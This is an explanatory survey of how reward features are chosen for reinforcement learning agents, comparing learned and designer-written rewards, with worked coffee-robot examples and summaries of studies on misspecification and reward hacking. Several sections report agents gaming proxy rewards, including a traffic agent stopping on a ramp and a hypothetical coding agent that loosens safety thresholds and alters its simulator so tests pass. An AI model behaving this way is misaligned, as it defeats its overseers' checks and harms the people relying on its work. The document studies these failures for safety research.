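# Automatic selection of reward features for reinforcement learning agents, and how learned rewards compare with designer-written ones

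## Reward functions and the features they are made of

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, that grades the result. Over many attempts, it shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher rewards. In most applications, the reward depends on a handful of measurable quantities, called reward features, such as a car's speed, the distance between a robot's hand and a person, or the angle of a pole that should stay upright. Engineers have traditionally picked these features by hand and refined them by trial and error. This is slow and easy to get wrong, which has led to interest in letting an algorithm do some or all of the choosing.

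### The basic vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the standard terms with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the agent's current situation, here the temperature. The actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy, and the temperature fluctuates until training improves the policy.

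A policy in operation produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's objective is the highest expected return, so a good policy will accept a poor reward now if better ones follow. Reward grades a moment, return a whole course of behaviour.

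The same scheme applies to language models in a simpler form. In Lambert's description, the state is a prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the whole answer receives a single reward, normally without discounting. That reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

### Four routes across a table

Several studies of reward features use a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), one feature measures the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to a laptop, within 0.3 metres, so passing over the laptop counts at any height. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a later version with eight features: the distances from the hand to a laptop, a human, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, the hand's height above the table, and the tilt of the cup. A list like this is a candidate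 set, from which some method must pick the features that matter.

A simplified version with invented numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the ground-truth reward, which the exercise treats as correct, is −1 for every second of travel and −5 for every second near the laptop. There is no discounting, and the robot can take four routes.

| Route | Travel time | Time near laptop | Return |
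| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 s | 2 s | −6 − 10 = −16 |
| B | 9 s | 0 s | −9 |
| C | 7 s | 1 s | −7 − 5 = −12 |
| D | 13 s | 0 s | −13 |

Route B is best, though A and C are faster and D keeps just as clear of the laptop. In symbols, this is a linear reward:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight, which sets how much the feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. Here φ₁ is 1 for every second of travel, φ₂ is 1 for every second near the laptop, and w = (−1, −5). Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the return is the same weighted sum of their totals along the route. For route A, those totals are (6, 2).

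That formula contains three decisions that people often run together, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats them separately: which features to include, what weights to give them, and whether to combine them as a weighted sum or in some other way. The distinction matters because different mistakes need different fixes. With a laptop weight of −1.5, the robot would take route C, and a better estimate of that weight would correct the error. If the reward left out the laptop altogether, no weight on travel time would lead the robot to choose B, since time alone can only favour the shortest route or the longest. A person chooses both the features and the weights of a designer-written reward, while a learned reward gets one or both from data.

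Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change any ranking, so, as Shi and Knox point out, only the direction of the weight vector matters. With two features, the only unknown is how many seconds of travel count as much as one second near the laptop, and the true number is five.

### Why weighted sums, and what they miss

Linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, are common. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) described the leading preference-learning methods of the time as linear in hand-coded features. The reward programs that language models now write are also mostly weighted sums, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). Linear rewards are appealing partly because a person can read the weights. They are also mathematically convenient, because each comparison between two behaviours cuts the space of possible weights with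 a flat plane, and efficient algorithms can search the region that remains. Shi and Knox also cite an argument from Ng and Russell's founding work in 2000 that linearity is not very restrictive, because any nonlinearity can go into the features.

A weighted sum cannot express a feature whose importance depends on another feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a test in which the robot must avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Suppose the reward uses two yes-or-no features, "near the laptop" and "cup is open". Being near the laptop with a closed cup should carry no penalty, so the first weight must be zero. Holding an open cup far from the laptop should carry no penalty either, so the second weight must also be zero. With both weights at zero, the robot receives no penalty for holding an open cup near the laptop.

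In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, which a person may rank in any order. Two features, the speed and angle of the shot, describe everything relevant. But a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, can only make faster shots always better or always worse, so a target at middle distance can never rank first. A linear reward would need further features, such as the distance to each target. Bıyık and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can represent curved relationships.

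How well the assumption of linearity holds depends largely on the features, and better features can make both examples linear. The coffee reward becomes linear again if "near the laptop and cup is open" is a feature of its own. In the standard pendulum task, as Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) describe it in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward penalises the squares of the angle, the angular velocity and the torque, which makes it nonlinear in the state but linear in the features. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) observes that any reward is linear if every combination of state, action and next state has its own feature, provided there are finitely many such combinations. This requires one weight per combination, and nothing learned about one carries over to another. In the experiments in *Continuous Inverse Optimal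 Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), the linear method needed fewer examples when suitable features were available, while the nonlinear method coped with much cruder features.

### Learning weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. The obvious difficulty is that people do not demonstrate perfectly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

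P(τ) = exp(w·Φ(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, Φ(τ) is its feature totals, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the true weights, a demonstrator at the coffee table takes B on 93.5% of trips, C on 4.7%, D on 1.7% and A on about 0.1%. The overall size of the weights now matters, because larger weights correspond to a more consistent demonstrator.

The method learns by finding the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the direction in which to adjust the weights is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the averages that the current model predicts. Suppose a careless demonstrator makes ten trips, six by B, three by C and one by A. The averages are 8.1 seconds of travel and 0.5 seconds near the laptop. If both weights start at zero, all four routes are equally likely and the model predicts 8.75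 and 0.75. Both predictions are too high, so both weights turn negative. The adjustment stops when the averages agree, at weights of roughly −1.1 and −2.7. Route B is still the best under these weights, but the demonstrator's carelessness has weakened the inferred preference for avoiding the laptop, so a second near it counts the same as only about 2.4 seconds of travel instead of the true five.

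*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that expected return under a linear reward depends only on the expected feature totals. An agent that matches the demonstrator's expected totals therefore earns the same expected return under the demonstrator's own weights, even if those weights remain unknown. This result is guaranteed only if the demonstrator's reward depends on no features outside the list.

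Many mixtures of behaviour can produce the same averages. The exponential formula picks the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two towns, two of which share their first stretch. A model that chooses turn by turn gives the separate route half the traffic and the other two a quarter each, purely because of the layout of the junctions, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Gleave and Toyer warn that when the outcomes of actions are random, the plain maximum-entropy model becomes biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. The remedy is to use causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

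The first large test used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route with 22 features, such as the miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. The model was then given the start and end points of trips that were not in its training data. On average, the route it rated most likely matched the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

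### Learning weights from comparisons

Guiding a many-jointed robot arm through a good demonstration is hard, and some behaviour is beyond any human demonstrator. An easier request is a preference query, which shows a person two behaviours and asks which is better. The usual model of the answers is that of Bradley and Terry, from 1952:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

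where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Routes B and C differ by 3, and the model predicts that people pick B 95.3% of the time. C and D differ by 1, and C wins 73.1% of the time. To learn from such data, an algorithm adjusts the reward until the recorded answers are as probable as possible.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the Bradley–Terry model to deep reinforcement learning, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, typically answering in three to five seconds, and each simulated robot task used about 700 answers. Christiano and colleagues liken the learned reward to a chess player's Elo rating, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Because people sometimes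 make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, they assumed that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes Bradley–Terry as the common link between preferences and rewards, and Lambert treats it as the canonical way to train reward models for language models.

### Why many rewards fit the same data

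A demonstrator who takes route B every time shows only that a second near the laptop counts for more than two seconds of travel. The true figure could be three seconds or fifty, and a thousand more trips across the same table would not narrow it down. Ziebart and colleagues mention the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every behaviour is optimal. Comparisons narrow the range. If a person correctly ranks all four routes as B, C, D, A, the figure must lie between 3.5 and 6.

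Noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones, because the rate of mistakes carries information about the size of the difference in return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the example here, if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the exact frequencies of 95.3% and 73.1% reveal return gaps of 3 and 1, and only the weights −1 and −5 produce those gaps. The result depends heavily on having unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and real people's choices are unlikely to fit that form.

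The ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, but rewards that agree in one setting can disagree when conditions change. If the laptop is moved, for example, the choice might be between a route with 8 seconds of travel, 1 of them near the laptop, and a route with 12 seconds of travel, none of them near it. At an exchange rate of three, the first route is better, scoring −11 against −12, but at a rate of five it scores −13 and the second route is better. Route B was the better choice at both rates before the laptop was moved. Skalse and colleagues show that if a reward may depend freely on the next state, data from one environment can leave it essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment behaves differently. Restricting the reward to a short list of features removes much of that freedom, provided they are the right features.

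### The reward for training and the score for judging

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the best reward to train an agent on can differ from the one that describes what people want. They distinguish between the reward, which the agent learns from, and fitness, which its designer uses to judge the agent's whole lifetime. They define an optimal reward function as the one that yields the highest expected fitness for a given agent across a given range of environments.

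In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many beat the best reward based on fitness alone. All of these penalised thirst, a feature that the fitness measure ignores. The size of the penalty also mattered, with fitness peaking at 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

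In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes, but in one version there was none for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes during that time, so the agent already knew how to get food when it appeared.

A reward that differs from what people want is called a proxy reward, a term that usually implies a problem. These experiments show that the difference can also be deliberate and useful, because an agent that learns slowly and explores at random may need guidance that the final goal does not supply. Reward shaping, which adds such guidance to an existing reward, rests on the same idea. The distinction remains in current work on iterative reward design, in which a language model proposes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the results inform a revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separates the training reward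 from the benchmark score that grades the trained agent, and the benchmark score corresponds to fitness.

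## What a designer's reward leaves out, and what the omission costs

Suppose the designer of the coffee robot forgets the laptop, so the reward is −1 for every second of travel. The four routes now score −6, −9, −7 and −13, and the robot takes route A, carrying the cup past the laptop for two seconds. Under the ground-truth reward, route A scores −16 and route B scores −9. The robot therefore earns 7 less than it would have on route B, a loss researchers call regret.

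Other mistakes can also make the same robot choose the wrong route. The designer may include the laptop but give it too small a weight. Or the designer may measure closeness badly, for instance with a detector whose range is too short to register the one second the robot spends near the laptop on route C.

| Flaw in the reward | Route taken | True loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop omitted | A | 7 |
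| Laptop weight of −1.5 instead of −5 | C | 3 |
| Detector misses the laptop on route C | C | 3 |

In the formula, leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A wrong weight can do as much damage, since any laptop weight between 0 and −1 also sends the robot along route A. But better data can correct a weight, and a better detector can correct a measurement, while nobody can correct an omission until they notice it. An underspecified feature differs from an omitted one because it is on the list, and the right data could still determine its weight.

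A reward that omits a feature also puts no limit on the damage the robot can do through that feature. If a fifth route took 5.9 seconds and kept the robot over the laptop the whole way, a robot with no laptop term in its reward would switch to it to save a tenth of a second, for a true return of −35.4. Even an incorrect laptop weight of −1.5 would keep the robot on C, because the new route would score −14.75.

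### Nine flawed rewards in simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort flawed rewards into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy reward and the true reward measure the same things but weight them differently. In an ontological error, they use different measures of the same concept, as when the proxy uses average speed instead of commuting time. In a scope error, the proxy covers only part of the relevant area or period, for example by measuring traffic on highways but not on local streets.

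Pan and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for omission. One of their proxy rewards, for a simulated government responding to COVID, counts health and economic costs but leaves out political cost. They classify it as ontological, but nothing in the proxy stands in for political cost, so it is an omission in the sense used here.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations: highway traffic, the COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. These were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show which kind of mistake is worse in general.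 The count also depends on how hard the agent optimises. The misweighted Atari proxy is counted as harmless, but it lowered the true reward when they trained the agent for longer.

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy rewards high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber the merging cars, can move freely, but the passengers in the stopped car don't get to their destination.

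In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of an outbreak. This scored well on the proxy reward because it kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules with no visible emergency might do a real government serious political harm. The insulin agent was trained to minimise medical risk, while the true reward was based on the patient's expected bill. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks prescribed enough extra insulin to make their treatment more expensive than the smaller networks' treatment.

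In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size instead of declining gradually. The proxy and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, so a designer who compared them on ordinary behaviour would have seen little sign of a problem. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector they tested did worse than chance or only slightly better on at least one task.

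### Why optimisation can turn an omission into a disaster

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical account of why harder optimisation makes an incomplete reward worse. In their model, the world has a number of attributes that a person values, and more of each is always better. Every attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The argument then rests on three premises:

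1. The attributes share limited resources, so that once the limit is reached, more of one requires less of another. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises strictly with every attribute.
2. The proxy mentions only some of the attributes, and rises strictly with each of those.
3. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the best possible value, and the world settles into a final state.

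Their Theorem 1 is that every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in the final state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility, which measures what the person wants, is the sum of these four attributes. Limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because the other two are hard to measure. The system might take the following path, given invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

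| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout. Utility also improves at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce at the start, but then falls below its starting level.

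In this example, the minimum of zero limits the loss. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which there is no such limit. First, for any level of utility u, however low, the states that are both possible and worth at least u must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must have a sufficiently low minimum. Optimizing any continuous, strictly increasing proxy will then eventually drive utility to u or below, whichever attributes it leaves out.

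The first condition is needed because, if utility is the sum of two attributes and the resource limit also applies to their sum, a robot can trade one for the other forever without any loss. The condition typically holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition is met if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and some further technical assumptions hold.

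### How realistic are the premises?

The premise about resources is the hardest to satisfy, because it requires every attribute to trade off against every other, and often they don't. For example, if the laptop is at the edge of the table, the shortest route never goes near it, so leaving the laptop out of the reward does no harm.

The second premise fails for rewards that can be fully satisfied. For example, once the thermostat can reliably keep the room near its target, using more energy does not increase its reward. The premise fits much better when the reward has no such limit, as with speed, profit or viewing time.

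The third premise describes a perfect optimiser, and real agents fall well short of one. This may be why so many incomplete rewards work in practice, because the agent is still at the stage shown in the first half of the table, where the proxy and utility rise together. Pan and colleagues' smaller networks behaved acceptably for much the same reason, but this protection weakens as training improves.

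Theorem 1 is also a modest claim on its own. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that its outcome may not even be suboptimal, since a person who cares little about an attribute may be content with it at its minimum. The alarming conclusion depends on the extra conditions of Theorem 2.

One of two proposed remedies is a robot that keeps every attribute left out of the reward at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility, but someone has to build a robot that avoids disturbing many things, some of them unknown.

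The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. If the robot wastes nothing, a person can always improve matters for a while by putting the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. At the start of the example, a little more revenue or engagement brings seven times as much utility for the same resources as a little more diversity or well-being. In the middle row, all four sensitivities are equal, and it's time to stop. Revision is useless against a robot that will sacrifice a huge amount of diversity for very little revenue, which is best switched off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person must know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those outside the proxy, so this remedy is of little use for something that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the two remedies together lead to the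 best possible state, under the assumptions of both.

### When an omission is harmless

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can safely leave something out of a reward. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If the proxy is unhackable, increasing it can never lower the true reward.

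In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of (1, 1, 1). A proxy of (1, 1, 0) leaves out the kitchen but is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy score never lowers the true value. If one cleaning plan scores higher on the proxy than another, it must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and the kitchen can offset at most one room. The robot may well leave the kitchen dirty, but it will never make things worse by raising its proxy score.

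A proxy of (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second plan is worth twice as much under the true reward. As a rule of thumb, omissions are safe in this setting if all the omitted features together matter no more than any single feature that is kept. The coffee robot's reward fails this test, since a second near the laptop counts five times as much as a second of travel.

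Wrong weights can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives every room a 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

These results assume that the robot always does exactly the same thing. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies that can involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. For example, suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time. The (1, 1, 0) proxy scores them 2 and 1.99, but their true values are 2 and 2.99. Considering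 only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of chance, does not restore safety.

Not every incomplete reward is dangerous. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. They rule out only a general guarantee against hacking. Whether a particular omission matters depends on which behaviours training is likely to produce and how much is lost when the rankings disagree.

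### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

When an agent can do almost anything, a designer's reward can leave out a great many things. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

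Marklund and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and compare two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want, which is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. The other is what happens when a highly capable agent fully optimises an arbitrary reward, which they expect to be far worse. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To reach V on average, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

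information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here v is the value of optimising an arbitrary reward, plus a small allowance for its variability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent can bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

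The strength of this result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount of information by suggesting that a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

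The bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you predict the value of another. A second theorem lets outcomes within a known group share the same value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. Using a short list of reward features assumes the opposite. If ten known features capture everything that matters about a robot's behaviour, ten weights are enough to evaluate every outcome, and the bound does not apply. The theorems are therefore relevant to agents whose range of action is too wide for a short list to be plausible. They also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent optimises the proxy perfectly.

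A third, more encouraging theorem shows that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on leaving things as they are, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The middle row of the recommendation example fits this pattern. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for straying too far from its starting point. This also limits what the model can achieve, and the theorem does not specify where to stop.

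### How people write rewards

All of this matters more because designers' mistakes are not rare. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts do on a very simple task. They recruited 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where the agent must drink before it can eat and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designers of the ten best agents each received a $10 bonus.

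Booth and colleagues then calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they could also be in opposite corners. The study had already supplied every feature the task needed, so the failures came from how the features were weighted. In real projects, the designer also has to think of the features.

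The most common cause was a misunderstanding of what a reward does. In their comments, 83% of the participants ranked the four conditions by how good each one was, without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. Under that reward, the agent's best plan is to stay by the water and drink for the rest of its life. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against this problem, yet gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and that reward failed when the food was far from the water.

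*Expectation Alignment* (2024) similarly attributes flawed rewards to the designer's mistaken beliefs about the agent and limited ability to work out what it will do. It proposes asking the designer questions aimed at these causes.

Designers usually find such mistakes by trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent reward. But trial and error tunes the reward to the setup the designer tests with. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards in the grid world with two discount factors and, for each factor, ranked the rewards by how well the agent did. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

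The experts' choices showed signs of the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because the participant might not have been using that algorithm. The study also covers only one toy task, though that task was much simpler than most real ones and more than half the experts still got it wrong.

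Published research on self-driving cars has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined the rewards in ten of them closely. For nine, they could calculate the return for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

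Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before it would earn more reward by staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns +10, a crash halfway earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when nine trips out of ten succeed, or one crash every 95 kilometres. Raising that to a million kilometres between crashes would require a penalty of about −1,000,000. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would favour driving at about 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

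Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is very large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

The crash tests concern the weight of a feature, but Knox and colleagues also warn about missing features. They list eight broad attributes of a good drive, including progress, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle and passengers' experience. A reward that counts progress but ignores passengers can produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently. Even official measures are narrow. Miles per collision covers only two of the eight attributes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that autonomous driving researchers still paid too little attention to reward design, and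 added that what counts as good driving varies with region, weather and road type.

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because testing had already exposed them. But testing can expose an omission only if it makes a difference in the settings the designer tries.

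### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make use of this limitation in *Inverse Reward Design*. A reward that worked well in the settings where the designer tested it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, but weak evidence about anything that never came up there. Inverse reward design infers the designer's true reward from the written reward and the setting it was written for.

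The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ)

Here Φ is the feature totals expected from an agent that follows the written reward in the training environment, and β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, given the written reward. This is the same idea as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the designer's choice of reward in place of a demonstrator's choice of route.

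Suppose the coffee robot's designer wrote "−1 per second" after testing it on an empty table. Every laptop weight would have led to the same behaviour there, so the written reward is no evidence about which laptop weight is right. If the robot started with 0, −5 and −10 as possible weights, it should keep all three. It can then judge each route by its lowest score under the three weights, which is −26 for A, −17 for C, −13 for D and −9 for B. The robot takes route B, though nobody told it to avoid the laptop.

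The inference changes if the laptop was on the table during testing. Suppose the designer could choose between a reward for time alone, which leads to route A, and one that also penalises the laptop, which leads to route B. With β = 1, a designer whose true laptop weight is −5 would choose time alone about 0.1% of the time, and a designer who doesn't care about the laptop would choose it about 95% of the time. If the designer chose time alone, the robot therefore concludes that the laptop is unimportant. This is reasonable if the designer watched the test carefully, but a designer who didn't notice where the cup was going could have chosen time alone despite caring about the laptop.

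Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps contain dirt and grass, but 5% of each test map is lava, which the designer never considered. The main measure was how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot has a feature that detects lava, but training provides no information about what weight it should have. In another version, two sensors give matching readings of the terrain during training, but one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for the lava if that reward relies on the wrong sensor. A robot using inverse reward design treats either sensor as an equally plausible basis for the reward, and goes to a target that both sensors detect. In both versions, it avoided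 the lava much more reliably than the literal robot did.

The harder versions have no lava detector. The robot receives 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer's reward is based on examples of dirt, grass and the target. The method still worked well when the reward was a weighted sum of those raw numbers, because lava produced unusual combinations whose value the training data did not determine. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot could take its uncertainty into account. The method can therefore handle a missing feature only if the robot's observations still distinguish lava from the familiar types.

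Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The robot's choice also depends on where the zero point of the reward scale is set, which is arbitrary. If one option scores zero under every possible reward, the robot chooses that option unless an alternative scores above zero under all of them. They tried several reference points for setting zero, and the average feature totals from training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were so similar. They expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will ultimately work better than avoiding them.

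Booth and colleagues say their experiment supports inverse reward design, since many of their experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the experiment also shows a weakness in the method, which models designers' mistakes as random. Most of the experts made the same mistake, and 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts. A robot that assumed those designers were competent would draw the wrong conclusions about what they wanted.

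## Criteria for judging a reward function

When people call a reward good, they may mean that it ranks behaviour as they would, that an agent trained on it behaves well, or that an agent learns from it quickly. A reward can have one of these qualities without the others. If the laptop is at the edge of the table, a reward based only on time trains the coffee robot perfectly, but it would rank routes wrongly on most other tables. If the robot receives a route's whole return only at the end, the reward ranks the routes correctly, but the robot isn't told which seconds lowered the return and may take a long time to learn.

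*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) counts both final performance and training speed as evidence of a good reward. It advises against relying on one kind of test, because the link between a reward and the performance of the agent trained on it is unclear.

### Judging a reward by the agent it trains

The usual test is to train an agent on the reward, then score its behaviour under the ground-truth reward or, where there isn't one, ask people to rate the behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, a rollout being one run of an agent. The method is slow, and it tests the reward and the training algorithm together, so an agent may do badly because the algorithm failed to learn from a good reward.

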